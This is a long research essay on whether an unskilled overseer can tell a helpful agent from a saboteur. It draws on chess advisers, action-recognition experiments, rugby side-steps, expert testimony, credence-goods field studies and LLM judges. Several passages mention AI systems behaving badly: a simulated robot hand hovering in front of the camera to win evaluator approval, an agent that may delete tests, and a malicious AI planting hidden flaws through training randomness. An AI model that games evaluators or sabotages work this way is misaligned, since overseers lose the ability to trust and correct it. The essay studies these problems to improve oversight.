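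This reduces the skill an observer needs, but not to zero. The program had an exact model of what every action would do and a rough estimate of how far each situation was from each goal. In a maze, it could get that estimate by counting squares. A chess beginner knows the rules and therefore what each move does, but can't tell whether a position is closer to a win. The manager at the parcel company doesn't even know what an edit to the software does.

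### Judging by results

A beginner who can't evaluate a chess position mid-game can still see who won at the end. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2008) writes that he is too weak at chess to tell Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, from an ordinary grandmaster by their moves. He would guess the same next move for both, yet he expects Kasparov to win. Similarly, a visitor to an unfamiliar city can't predict any of the turns a friend will take on the way to the airport, but can predict that they will get there.

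Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* makes the point more precisely by comparing Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Kasparov, with RandomBlue, which picks each move at random using the probabilities that the observer would assign to Deep Blue's moves in the same position. The observer's predictions for any single move are therefore the same for both, so no single move can distinguish them. But the observer expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue, because a strange move is probably a good one that the observer failed to see if Deep Blue made it, and probably just bad if RandomBlue did.

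Results become more important as agents improve. People used to explain early chess programs' moves by their quirks, such as a tendency to move the queen a lot. The Future of Life Institute notes that such explanations stopped working as the programs got better, and that the best way to predict a move became to ask which one would win.

Yudkowsky reasons from a known goal to a result. He says the visitor must already know that the friend wants to reach the airport, can plan and knows the city. An overseer, however, has to reason from results to the goal. One reader objected that a pinball always ends up in the hole at the bottom, although nobody can predict its path and it has no goal. Another reader's comment suggests that the sign of a goal is instead a result that stays the same while the actions change to suit the circumstances. A driver who finds the road closed takes another one, but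 a pinball that meets a barrier doesn't look for a way around it.

Suppose the chess adviser's pupil would win 70% of his games with a helper and 20% with a saboteur. Each loss then favors sabotage by a likelihood ratio of 0.8 / 0.3, or about 2.7, and five losses in a row raise the probability of sabotage from 10% to 94%. The observer can count losses without any chess skill, but she needs some idea of how good a helper would be. If the pupil would win only 30% of his games with a clumsy helper, the ratio falls to 1.14, and she needs 33 losses in a row to pass 90%.

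Evidence from results also arrives late, after the pupil has lost the games. It helps only if the competing goals lead to results the overseer can tell apart. The five passing tests at the parcel company fit either of the agent's possible goals. The bill for a sixth parcel, which the manager can read, may fit only one of them.

### Correcting for the overseer's mistakes

An overseer's errors do less damage if someone knows what they are. If the chess novice ranked the moves in reverse 80% of the time, anyone who knew this could reverse his rankings and get a likelihood ratio of 2.7 instead of 1.36.

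Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, develop a related idea for training AI systems on human feedback. They want to infer the overseer's values rather than the agent's goal. One of their examples comes from an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. The hand sometimes hovered between the ball and the camera, and evaluators approved because they thought it was holding the ball. If the trainers had known what the evaluators believed, they could have credited the approval to grasping instead of hovering.

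Lang and Forré describe each piece of behavior by its features, such as whether a program works or contains a security hole. The overseer's score adds up the features she believes are present, each weighted by how much she values it. The true value is the same weighted sum over the features actually present. They aim to recover the true values from her scores.

Suppose she reviews a working program and misses its security hole. If she never notices a hole in any program, her scores contain no information about how she feels about holes, and a system learning from her could even conclude that she likes them. But suppose she also reviews a second program that looks the same to her except that she notices its hole. She gives the first program 2 points and the second −3. From the difference, the system can infer that a hole lowers her score by 5 points, and so the first program should also have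 scored −3.

Their main result describes what remains uncertain when the model of her beliefs is known:

ambiguity = Λ(ker(E) ∩ V)

V is the set of values she might have, E turns those values into the scores she would give, and Λ turns the same values into true scores. The kernel, ker(E), contains the changes in her values that would leave all her scores the same. The ambiguity is the effect those changes could have on the true scores. The ambiguity disappears if every combination of features that can really occur is a weighted sum of combinations she believes she has seen. In the example, noticing one security hole was enough to remove the ambiguity.

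The model has to include every feature the observer cares about, which of those features she believes each piece of behavior has, and which it really has. It also assumes that she scores consistently. Lang and Forré prove that an inexact model can be enough, provided it can reproduce every pairing of true scores and feedback that the exact model allows and leaves no ambiguity of its own. They suggest building such a model from large general-purpose AI models but have not tested this.

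Somebody still has to know about the security hole that the unskilled overseer missed. The proposal moves the need for domain skill from her to whoever builds the model of her beliefs. If another AI system builds it, she would have to trust that system's description of code she cannot read.

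## Must people be able to perform an action to see what it is for?

Almost anyone can tell when someone is playing the violin, though few people can play it. Cognitive scientists have long disagreed about how observers recognize actions, and have mostly studied bodily movements such as reaching, waving and running. Their experiments are relevant to the overseer's problem because some participants could not perform the actions they watched.

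Motor simulation theories hold that people understand an action by covertly performing it. When an observer sees a hand grasp a cup, her brain prepares the commands for the same grasp without sending them to her muscles. She understands the grasp because she knows what she is doing when she issues those commands. The neuroscientist Giacomo Rizzolatti and his colleagues proposed the best-known version after they discovered mirror neurons in macaques. These brain cells are active both when the monkey acts and when it sees another individual do the same thing.

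Perceptual theories hold that vision and memory are enough to tell what an action is for. *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions* (Vannuscorps and Caramazza, 2023) describes a version in which the observer breaks a movement down into postures and motions and compares them with stored descriptions of known actions. Once she finds a match, she can recall the action's usual purpose.

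Teleological theories, such as the one Csibra (2003) describes in *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy*, are closer to inverse planning. In these theories, the observer asks which outcome the movement would bring about efficiently.

The theories make different predictions about an observer who can't perform an action. If motor simulation is necessary, she should have trouble understanding the action however often she has seen it. If perceptual theories are right, she should do well with any action she has seen often. On a teleological theory, she could understand even a movement she has never seen, if she knows what it brings about and how much effort the alternatives would take.

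Experiments on "understanding" an action can measure three different abilities. Recognizing an action means putting it in a known category, such as playing the violin. Predicting its outcome means saying what will happen next, such as when the bow will change direction. Attributing a goal means saying what the action is for, such as whether the violinist is playing to practice, earn money or annoy a neighbor.

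### People born without arms

Vannuscorps and Caramazza ran the strongest test of whether recognition requires simulation. They compared eight people born with absent or severely shortened arms with 27 people of similar age who had typical arms. The brain appears to have no motor commands for a limb that never existed, so the eight could not covertly imitate ordinary arm movements. However, the group was varied, and one member had working hands attached close to her shoulders.

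In the first experiment, an actress mimed 20 familiar actions, such as playing the guitar, with no objects in view. Participants saw the first third of a second of each action, then a slightly longer clip, and so on through 14 clips. The typical participant without arms recognized an action after 4.3 clips, and the typical control after 4.7. The data were six times more likely if the people without arms were at least as good as the controls than if they were worse.

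The second experiment made the actions much harder to see. Participants watched 12 dots of light that marked an actor's head and main joints, with the rest of the body invisible. Of the 40 actions, 20 depended on the arms, such as fishing, and 20 did not, such as walking backward. In a third experiment, participants saw ordinary video of an actor miming the same 20 arm actions.

| Actions recognized, out of 20 | Born without arms | Controls |
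|---|---|---|
| Arm actions shown as dots (median) | 10 | 14 |
| Other actions shown as dots (median) | 18 | 17 |
| The same arm actions on ordinary video (average) | 19.9 | 19.5 |

The people without arms had trouble only with arm actions, and only when they saw the actions as dots. The medians for the dots leave out one participant who was also born without legs. That participant did worse than the controls on both kinds of action, as one would expect if simulation helps.

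Vannuscorps and Caramazza suggest that an observer who can't immediately match a movement to memory has to keep it in mind while working out what it is. Covertly imitating the movement may help keep it in mind for longer, much as repeating a phone number does. Imitating it may also let the observer identify the action directly, just as some patients who can no longer recognize letters by sight can still identify them by tracing their shapes.

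In *Typical action perception and interpretation without motor simulation* (2016), Vannuscorps and Caramazza first concluded from eight experiments that people born without typical arms perceive, predict and comprehend arm actions as efficiently as anyone else. When the actions were shown as moving dots, three of the five people they tested did worse with arm actions, but two did slightly better, and the researchers took those two as proof that vision is enough even under extreme conditions. They later noticed that about 30% of people with typical arms would show an even larger advantage for arm actions, so the two might have done better still if they had been able to simulate the actions. After testing three more people, they concluded that simulation is unnecessary for familiar actions in plain view but helps when the evidence is poor.

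Eight people is a small sample, and some of the statistical support is weak. When the researchers compared all eight with the controls on the arm actions shown as dots, the data favored a deficit by a factor of only 1.6. The evidence that the deficit was specific to arm actions was stronger, with a factor of 6.8.

Moving dots are also artificial, but tests with pictures of hands give similar results. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* describes how people are slower to say whether a picture shows a left or a right hand if they would find its position hard to copy. Vannuscorps and Caramazza report that people born without arms show typical performance on this task when the hand postures are simple. However, another study found atypical performance with more complex postures in people born with one malformed hand.

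### Patients who can no longer act

People who have never had arms may have developed unusually good vision to compensate. Such compensation is less likely in people who become unable to act in adulthood. Over three years, a patient known as J.R. found it harder and harder to carry out actions as a disease destroyed the brain areas that control movement. Vannuscorps and Caramazza report that J.R. still recognized other people's actions as quickly and accurately as healthy people did.

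*Preserved Tool Knowledge in the Context of Impaired Action Knowledge* describes a similar patient, AA, who put his hands and fingers in the wrong positions when he used tools or mimed using them. He could still match gestures to the right tools about as well as healthy people. However, the paper notes that some of his recognition tests may not have measured the knowledge he had lost. His mistakes were in the position and timing of his movements, while the wrong answers in those tests were different actions altogether.

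Many other patients with damage to the motor system have trouble recognizing actions, and Rizzolatti and colleagues cite such cases as compelling support for simulation. But the damage usually extends beyond the motor system, and most of these patients also have problems with attention or other abilities. Researchers who disrupt the motor cortex with magnetic pulses face the same difficulty, because the pulses also affect connected visual areas. One patient who cannot perform actions but recognizes them normally is therefore stronger evidence against the need for simulation than many patients who have trouble with both are for it.

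### What infants conclude from a reach

These experiments and cases mostly concern recognition. Infant studies come closer to testing goal attribution, and often use a method that Amanda Woodward published in 1998. An infant repeatedly watches a person reach for one of two toys, such as a bear on the left rather than a ball on the right. The toys then switch places, and the person reaches either for the bear in its new position or for the ball, which is now on the left. Infants tend to look longer at events that differ in some important way from what they have seen before. Six-month-olds look longer when the person reaches for the ball, which suggests that they thought the person wanted the bear.

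Three-month-olds, who can't yet reach for and grasp things, look equally long at both. But after practicing with Velcro-covered "sticky mittens" that let them pick up toys, they respond as older infants do. Supporters of simulation conclude that infants learn what reaching is for by doing it. According to *The sticky mittens paradigm*, a critical review, six-month-olds who are good at grasping are also better at predicting what other people are reaching for, but most evidence of this kind is only correlational. In *A Pre‐registered sticky mittens study*, van den Berg, Libertus and colleagues (2022) found that two weeks of daily practice did not even improve Swedish infants' own reaching. They did not test how the infants interpreted other people's reaches.

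Other experiments suggest that infants can attribute a goal to an action without being able to perform it. In *Infants attribute goals even to biomechanically impossible actions*, Southgate, Johnson and Csibra (2008) found that they do this even for movements no human body could make. *Goal representation in the infant brain* reports that activity in one region of infants' brains reflects the goals of actions they can't perform.

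Woo, Liu and Spelke (2023), in *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches*, offer a way to reconcile these findings. In Woodward's experiment, the reach fits two goals equally well, getting the bear and touching whatever is on the left, so an infant with no prior expectation has no reason to favor either. Woo and colleagues therefore gave three-month-olds evidence that distinguished the two goals.

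| What the infants had seen | Average look at a reach for a different toy | Average look at a reach to a different place |
|---|---|---|
| Same toy, same place | 22.0 seconds | 22.0 seconds |
| Same toy, two places | 13.2 seconds | 9.5 seconds |
| Two toys, same place | 7.3 seconds | 13.2 seconds |

When the person had reached for the same toy in two places, the infants looked longer if she then reached for a different toy. When an actor had reached for two toys in one place, they looked longer if he then reached somewhere else. The second result held even when the actor moved to a new seat and his hand had to take a new path. In another experiment, the person's hand fell onto a toy, and the infants showed no sign of attributing a goal.

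On this account, infants can infer a goal before they have practice if the evidence is clear enough, and practice changes what they expect. For example, it teaches them that people usually reach to get objects or that touching a toy makes something happen to it. The comparison is imperfect because the pandemic forced Woo and colleagues to run all but the first experiment over video calls. A further experiment that restored one of the original conditions, an actor who used both hands, gave the same result.

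### Deceptive movements

Unlike the people in these experiments, rugby players often try to hide what they are doing. In a side-step, an attacker with the ball pretends to run one way and then runs past the defender on the other side. He turns his head and shoulders and plants a foot in the false direction, but keeps his center of mass from moving far so that he can still change course. His center of mass is therefore a reliable signal of where he will go, while his head, shoulders and foot are misleading.

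Brault, Bideau and colleagues (2012), in *Detecting Deception in Movement*, showed virtual attackers to 14 professional players and 14 students who had never played. Each attacker disappeared partway through his run, and participants said which way he would have gone. When he vanished a tenth of a second after a key footstep, the professionals judged about 82% of the side-steps correctly. The novices judged about 24% correctly, far below the 50% expected from guessing. The novices' answers followed the deceptive signals more closely, while the professionals' followed the attacker's center of mass.

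Reversing the novices' answers would correct most of their answers about side-steps but spoil almost all of their answers about honest runs, because they were right about 97% of the honest runs at the same point. This differs from the previous chess example, where someone who knew that a novice usually ranked the moves in reverse could correct for it. Brault and colleagues showed two side-steps for every honest run, and in that mixture the novices were right about 49% of the time, so their judgments were almost no help in predicting where the attacker would go.

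A second experiment let 12 professionals and 12 novices move to intercept the attacker. The novices started after an average of 193 milliseconds and the professionals after 268. When the attacker side-stepped, the novices first moved the wrong way 42% of the time and the professionals 14%. Some of the professionals' advantage may have come from waiting longer, since both groups judged side-steps better as they saw more of the movement.

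*Detection of deceptive motions in rugby from visual motion cues* (Lynch, Olivier and colleagues, 2019) tested whether showing novices the honest signal would help them. Seven expert players and nine novices saw the attacker's whole body, a small sphere marking his center of gravity, or both. The success rates cover honest runs as well as side-steps.

| What participants saw | Experts | Novices |
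|---|---|---|
| Whole body | 87.5% | 67.8% |
| Center of gravity only | 50.6% | 47.0% |
| Both | 87.8% | 69.0% |

Adding the sphere barely helped the novices, and without the body even the experts were guessing. If the experts used the center of gravity at all, they must have combined it with other cues, so telling a novice which signal to trust does not replace experience in interpreting it.

Neither rugby study shows which part of that experience matters, because professional players have both performed side-steps and faced them. *Frontoparietal, Cerebellum Network Codes for Accurate Intention Prediction in Altered Perceptual Conditions* (Ceravolo, Schaerlaeken and colleagues, 2021) has the same problem. It reports that trained violinists were better than people without musical training at telling from moving dots whether a violinist meant to play softly or loudly, but the violinists had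 also spent years watching other musicians. Comparing rugby players with experienced referees who had never played would help to separate the effect of performing an action from the effect of watching it.

The rugby studies also tested prediction rather than recognition of the attacker's ultimate goal. The novices knew throughout that he wanted to get past them, but they wrongly predicted how he would do it. Still, they failed because they relied on signals that he could easily fake, as a dishonest adviser can fake confidence.

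### When expectations replace evidence

An observer who learns little from watching an action can still rely on what she expected beforehand. Chambon, Domenech and colleagues (2011), in *What Are They Up To?*, measured how much people do this. In one experiment, 30 people watched a hand start to move a block and had to say whether the hand was going to lift, rotate or transport it. In another, 30 other people watched a hand make three moves that together built one of three shapes. They had to name the last move, which required working out the intended shape.

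Both groups also watched longer clips that showed enough of the movement to make the answer obvious. One act or shape came up more often than the others in these clips, so participants learned to expect it. In the shorter test clips, every option was equally common, so this expectation no longer helped. The table shows how often participants answered correctly.

| Length of final movement shown | Expected act | Unexpected act | Expected shape | Unexpected shape |
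|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.48 seconds | 57% | 38% | 65% | 41% |
| 1.56 seconds | 69% | 62% | 78% | 62% |
| 1.64 seconds | 96% | 91% | 99% | 93% |

People relied on their expectations most when they had seen the least, and more for shapes than for single acts. With clips of middle length, the gap between expected and unexpected answers was 16 percentage points for shapes and 7 for acts. Chambon and colleagues' explanation is that the same moves can be part of several shapes, so seeing a move clearly does not settle what it is for. In two further experiments, participants watched two players and judged whether the second was cooperating. Expectations about the player's reputation also had more influence than expectations did for single acts on objects.

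This is how a Bayesian observer should behave, and it works well as long as her expectations are accurate. But it makes her more likely to misjudge unusual cases. Before participants had learned to expect a particular shape, they were right about half the time with the shortest clips. Afterward, they were right only 41% of the time when the hand was building something else. An overseer who can't interpret an agent's actions and has always found it honest will probably judge it honest again, even if it is one of the rare agents that are not.

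### From bodily movement to intellectual work

The people born without arms probably had domain skill for everyday actions, much as a chess commentator can have it without playing well. They had watched other people's arms all their lives and knew what guitars and scissors were for. Even the three-month-olds could see which toy the hand touched. These experiments are good evidence that people can see what an action is for without being able to perform it, but they are little evidence about observers who also can't tell what the action achieves, such as the parcel company manager looking at her agent's edits.

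Recognizing an action also reveals less about its goal in intellectual work than in simple physical acts. Someone who mimes cutting with scissors is almost certainly pretending to cut something. A chess beginner can recognize that a knight has captured a pawn, and the manager may recognize that the agent has deleted a test, but each action could serve opposite goals. The chess and test examples are more like the shapes in Chambon and colleagues' work than the single acts, so expectations probably matter a great deal.

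The experiment with dots suggests that being able to perform a task helps most when the evidence is unfamiliar or incomplete. If the same is true of programming, a manager who cannot program is at a particular disadvantage, because nearly everything in the code is unfamiliar to her. This is only a guess, since no one in these experiments was judging intellectual work.

*An action-observation method for studying social perception* (Liu and Enns, 2024) reviews an experiment that involved a mental task. People looked for objects in photographs of a cluttered office while a webcam filmed them. Other people watched the videos without seeing the photographs or the searchers' answers. Their ratings of how often the searchers moved their eyes and how pleased they looked accounted for 63% of the variation in search performance. When people searched a real office, ratings of head movement and activity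 accounted for more than 36%. The viewers could therefore tell a good deal about how well the search was going without doing it. But they were not inferring what the searchers wanted, and they relied on faces and movements, which the manager cannot see in an edited file.

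## Can a novice tell a helpful expert from a harmful one?

A juror may hear two engineers disagree about why a bridge collapsed and have to decide which one to believe without being able to check their calculations. Plato raised a similar problem in the *Charmides*, where Socrates wonders whether anyone but a doctor can tell a real doctor from a pretender. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) studies the case in which a novice hears two experts contradict each other. The novice has no opinion on the subject that she trusts, and she can't become an expert before she has to decide. Goldman describes five kinds of evidence the novice could use.

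| Evidence | How it could help | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The experts' arguments | One expert answers every objection and the other doesn't | A practiced debater can seem better informed than she is |
| Agreement from other experts | Several people have reached the same conclusion | They may all be repeating one person's opinion |
| Ratings and credentials | People who know the field have tested the expert | The field's own standards may be poor |
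| Interests and biases | One expert has a reason to lie and the other doesn't | Both may have one, or the whole field may share a bias |
| Track record | The expert's earlier answers turned out to be right | The novice can rarely find out what they were |

A novice can't easily judge experts by their arguments, because most of the premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that she can't check them. She usually can't tell how well they support the conclusion either. But she can notice when one expert rebuts every point and the other rebuts none, and infer that the first probably knows more. Goldman considers quick and fluent replies a much weaker sign, because coaching can produce them and courts have created a lucrative market for witnesses with a convincing manner.

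Counting the experts on each side can mislead her if they copy one another. Suppose the novice is undecided about a claim and knows that each expert is right 80% of the time. One expert's support raises the probability of the claim to 80%, and an independent colleague's support raises it to 94%. If the colleague merely repeats what he heard, the probability stays at 80%. Goldman proves that it also stays there if the colleague agrees only some of the time, provided he is just as likely to agree when the first expert is wrong. His support adds something only if:

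P(he agrees | the first expert believes the claim and it is true) > P(he agrees | the first expert believes the claim and it is false)

A novice could reasonably believe that two scientists who ran separate experiments reached their views independently. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a novice may assume independence until she learns otherwise, but Goldman replied that people in one field have very often learned from the same sources. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that siding with the larger number of experts is often a bad idea but argues that Goldman's proof depends on an illegitimate assumption.

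Evidence about interests is often easier to get. Goldman cites a survey of research on new cancer drugs in which 38% of studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of studies sponsored by drug companies. Bias may not explain all of this difference, because companies may choose to study their more promising drugs.

Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence, because some questions that only an expert can answer today will be easy for anyone to answer later. His example is a prediction that there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe in 2130. Few people can check the calculation now, but on the day, anyone there will be able to see whether it was right. Someone who knows nothing about air conditioning can also tell whether a repair has made the room cool again. A doctor whose patients keep recovering is probably not just lucky, because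 doctors choose among tens of thousands of medicines.

However, Goldman is mainly asking which expert is more likely to be right. An overseer who suspects sabotage must also consider that an expert can know the right answer and deliberately give a wrong one. A saboteur who has mastered the subject could win the debate and hold the best credentials. Of the five kinds of evidence, only evidence about an expert's interests bears directly on the expert's goal. A record of good advice is also some evidence of good intentions, but a patient saboteur can build one.

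### Chess with dishonest advisers

*Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) proposed studying this problem with chess programs that advise a weaker player. Some programs would aim to make the player win and others to make the player lose. A hostile adviser would have to recommend moves that look good but turn out badly several moves later, because the player would soon stop listening if its moves were plainly terrible. A friendly adviser would also have trouble persuading the player, because the best move can look weak to the player and a hostile adviser can say anything that a friendly one can.

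Miller and colleagues also explain why it can be sensible to follow an adviser who is probably hostile. Suppose a prize lies behind one of ten doors, and there is a 20% chance that the adviser is friendly. Following the advice wins the prize 20% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

In 2023, a group of volunteers tried a version of this with human advisers. *Deception Chess*, the organizer's account of the first game, describes a player who played against a computer with advice from three stronger players, two of whom were secretly trying to make him lose. He won, but afterward he assigned a 70% probability to one of the liars being the honest adviser.

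He judged each move by whether it would leave him in a better position than the alternatives, and paid little attention to the advisers' honesty. He found this much easier than thinking of a good move himself. He also gave a lot of weight to unanimous advice. This was sound because one of the three advisers was honest, so any move they all recommended had the honest adviser's support.

The liar he trusted had planned to win his confidence with almost entirely honest advice and betray him later, but the computer played so badly that the game ended before he could. Even a strong player could not have identified the liar from his good advice in the opening.

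At move 21, the honest adviser recommended advancing the queen. The trusted liar also thought this was the best move, so he invented a worry that the queen might get trapped. The player believed him and chose a quieter move. Later computer analysis showed that the queen really could have been trapped, so the liar had accidentally saved the player from a possibly losing blunder. The exchange earned the liar more of the player's trust and made the honest adviser look dishonest. Near the end, the honest adviser's best idea, a strong pawn move, also made him look dishonest because it looked like a needless sacrifice.

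The other liar, who was also a better chess player than the man he was advising, said that by the end he was 90% sure who the honest adviser was, and he was right. He didn't know the other two advisers' roles, but because he knew his own, he had only two people to choose between. His success is consistent with the idea that skill in a domain helps people tell which goal an agent is pursuing, but it is only one person's guess.

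In the second game, the player was new to chess and the advisers were much stronger, rated about 1900. He said afterward that he had been sure one adviser was lying. He hadn't understood that there were two liars, but when the organizer told him, he picked the other one with 90% confidence. He still lost. With time running out, the adviser he distrusted urged him to capture a rook with his knight. The honest adviser insisted that this was a horrible blunder, but the player captured the rook at once, and his opponent took his queen.

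His misunderstanding may have hurt his play as well as his guess. If only one of three advisers is lying, any move that two of them support has at least one honest supporter, but with two liars, both supporters could be lying. Earlier in the game, the honest adviser had strongly recommended trading queens, and the player had followed the two liars instead.

So the player who won had misjudged his advisers, while the loser had judged his correctly. An overseer who can compare the options herself can make good decisions without knowing who is honest. If she can't, knowing who is lying lets her doubt the right adviser, but she still needs time to act on that knowledge and someone else's advice to follow. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* describes the same choice, between judging the issue and judging the reliability of the people who testify about it, and treats the first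 as extremely unpromising for a novice. Judging the issue worked for the winning player because he had some domain skill and could recognize many good moves once someone suggested them.

Two games can illustrate these possibilities but can't show how common they are. The organizer had hoped for a larger difference in skill in the first game, and each game allowed only three hours for all the moves and discussion. The second player misread chess notation and at least once made a different move from the one his advisers had suggested. One commenter replied that confusion and lack of time are part of the real problem and belong in the experiment. The organizer was worried that the liars seemed to have a greater advantage in the second game. The second player couldn't follow a line of play for more than a move or two, so the advisers had to argue from general principles, and the honest one found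 it harder to show that his suggestions were better.

### Sellers who know more than their customers

Economists have run much larger experiments on credence goods, which are services whose quality the buyer can't judge even after receiving them. A driver whose mechanic has replaced the brakes knows that the car stops, but not whether the old brakes would have lasted another year. The seller can exploit this by doing more than the customer needs (overtreatment) or by billing for more than they did (overcharging).

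*Don't get taken for a ride* (Balafoutas, 2013) describes 348 taxi rides that five undercover passengers took in Athens. Some named their destination in Greek, as a local would. Others added, in Greek or in English, that they didn't know the city. Drivers hardly ever took the apparent locals on detours, while the strangers' detours were about twice as long on average. Most of the drivers were honest, but about 20% of the English speakers paid more than the correct fare for the distance, compared with about 5% of the Greek speakers, who presumably knew the national fare rules.

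*What Drives Taxi Drivers?* (Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues, 2011), an early report on the project, explains why the researchers chose taxis. A mechanic who replaces a good part may be greedy, incompetent or overcautious, but a long detour rarely has an innocent explanation. The researchers' passengers left the same taxi stand a minute or two apart, carrying hidden GPS devices. If drivers had been getting lost or avoiding traffic, the locals should have had equally long detours. The researchers could infer the drivers' motives by comparing rides, but a passenger who takes one ride has nothing to compare it with.

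Being able to check the result may not help the customer either. *Insurance causes costs of services to rise* (2016), a University of Cologne press release, describes how Sutter, Kerschbamer and Neururer took identical computers to 61 Austrian repair shops. Each computer had one broken memory part that should have taken no more than half an hour to fix. All the customers said they needed a receipt, and some added that their insurance would pay. The average bill was €70.17 without insurance and €128.68 with it. Most of the difference came from working time, which averaged 33 minutes without insurance and 61 minutes with it on the invoices that listed hours. Five shops also carried out useless extra repairs for insured customers.

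Of the 61 shops, 58 returned a working computer. A customer who judged them by whether the computer started would have been satisfied with nearly all of them, including those that cheated her. A record of successful repairs shows that a shop can fix computers, but it is weak evidence of whether the shop is also trying to inflate the bill.

Medical advice is harder to interpret, because an expert can be honestly wrong. Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel (2017), in *Health Services as Credence Goods*, sent one patient to 180 Swiss dentists with the same X-ray. He had slight enamel damage that needed no filling, according to national guidelines and four reference dentists. But 50 of the dentists (28%) recommended treatment. They proposed between one and six fillings each, in 13 different teeth overall.

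Dentists with more free time recommended unnecessary treatment more often. Each extra day the patient would have had to wait for an appointment lowered the chance of such a recommendation by more than one percentage point. Gottschalk and colleagues conclude that dentists with spare time recommend unnecessary treatment to fill it. Misread X-rays could also explain such wide disagreement, and would fit this pattern if worse dentists have fewer patients. The patient would have paid about 535 Swiss francs on average for the unnecessary work, and could not have told whether the dentist was greedy or mistaken.

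### What a customer can use without the seller's knowledge

Balafoutas advises customers to seem less clueless, for instance by memorizing a few technical terms before they visit a garage. Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter (2023), in *Credence goods markets, online information and repair prices*, tested something similar in Germany. They loosened the memory modules in laptops, so that the laptops only beeped and showed a black screen. Any repair shop could see and fix the fault as soon as it opened the case. A website that explains such beeps gave the memory as the most likely cause and the main board as the next most likely. The customers' emails to the shops differed in what they said about the fault or the price.

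| What the customer wrote | Average price |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the cause or the price | €38.21 |
| The memory may be the problem (correct) | €44.85 |
| Go ahead if it costs less than €50 | €47.09 |
| The main board may be the problem (wrong) | €67.10 |
| Go ahead if it costs less than €200 | €86.86 |

The average for the wrong guess excludes one shop that charged €450. Including it would raise the average to €84.50. Customers who guessed correctly did not save money, and those who guessed wrong paid considerably more. The wrong guess should have made little difference to the work, since 26 of 30 repair shops in a later survey said it would add little or no time. A customer who has looked up the beeps can't know whether her guess is right, so on average she does better not to mention it.

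In experiments in Chinese hospitals, the share of patients with flu-like symptoms who received a prescription fell from 64% to 39% when they indicated that they knew about the misuse of antibiotics. Gottschalk and colleagues, who cite these experiments, point out that such knowledge applies to any patient with flu, whereas whether a tooth needs a filling depends on that tooth. When their own patient told dentists that he had sent his X-ray to a website for another opinion, the rate of unnecessary recommendations did not change significantly.

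A visible price list did predict better advice from the dentists. Swiss rules require practices to display their price level, but 60% did not. Those that did were significantly less likely to recommend unnecessary treatment, possibly because dentists who follow one rule tend to follow others. A patient can look for a price list without knowing anything about teeth, but if patients began choosing dentists this way, a dishonest dentist could easily put one up.

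Other customers' ratings were also informative. Kerschbamer and colleagues took laptops with the same fault to the 58 repair shops in Berlin that had at least three online reviews. Shops with above-average ratings charged €43.48 on average, and those with below-average ratings charged €59.52, a difference that was only just statistically significant. The reviewers could not have known what the repairs should have cost. They wrote mainly about whether the staff were friendly and the repair worked, and only occasionally about the price. In the earlier experiment, the badly rated shops also took the most advantage of a customer's wrong guess or high price limit, so they were not simply expensive.

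The reviewers rated the service they could see, which happened to correlate with honesty they could not see. A friendly, skillful cheat would also have earned good reviews. The ratings also stopped being useful where sellers could have influenced them. The review site Yelp separates out reviews it considers less reliable, and among those, more positive reviews were correlated with higher prices.

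Customers can also protect themselves by getting a second opinion. Bindra, Kerschbamer and colleagues (2020), in *Reveal it or conceal it*, took computers with a harder fault to 103 German shops. Both memory modules were dead, which nobody could see by opening the case, and about a quarter of the shops failed to repair the machine. Some customers mentioned that another shop had found a hardware problem or had declared the machine beyond repair. Neither remark significantly changed the success rate. Of the shops that heard the machine was beyond repair, 79% fixed it anyway, so they weren't just repeating the first opinion. But successful repairs cost about 20% more on average when the customer had mentioned another shop.

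Bindra and colleagues then used their data to estimate the cost of three strategies, including the €750 price of a replacement if a shop recommended one.

| Strategy | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Visit one shop and follow its advice | €277 |
| Visit one shop, mention an earlier opinion and follow its advice | €347 |
| Visit two shops, tell neither about the other and take the cheaper offer | €223 |

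Choosing the cheaper of two repair quotes saved about €27, less than the extra diagnosis cost (about €38). Most of the benefit of visiting a second shop came from customers who would otherwise have thrown away a computer that another shop could fix. They would benefit whether the first shop was dishonest or just couldn't find the fault, without needing to know which.

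## How well do language models judge answers they could not have produced?

Many LLM judges grade answers without even a simple test of whether those answers work. Most experiments with these judges measure how well they distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. Identifying an agent's goal is a separate ability that most of these experiments don't measure.

### The dispute over checking and doing

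Checking a finished sudoku takes much less time than solving one. In December 2022, Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, argued in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* that most work is likewise easier to evaluate than to do. He noted that sports fans can tell who is winning a game they could never play at that level, and that buyers can compare smartphones they could not build. He concluded that AI systems could do most of the research on aligning AI while people concentrated on evaluating it.

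His most detailed example is peer review at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. He estimates that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and about 12 to review, yet review committees agree 77% of the time on whether to accept one. Some of that agreement is chance, since two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would agree 62.5% of the time.

Leike also gives exceptions. Signing your name is easier than telling whether a given squiggle is your signature. Work designed to deceive may be much harder to check than honest work. For example, a malicious AI system could plant a hidden flaw in a model by controlling only the random numbers used in training, and a reviewer who didn't know this was possible would miss it. If nobody dares to run a suspicious program, rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding a flaw in it.

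John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, rejects the general rule that checking an answer is easier than producing one. His counterexample is that anyone can write a computer program that eventually stops, but no method can tell for every program whether it will stop. Part of the argument for the rule is that most computer scientists believe P ≠ NP, which would mean that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. But NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so the conjecture doesn't apply to problems outside NP.

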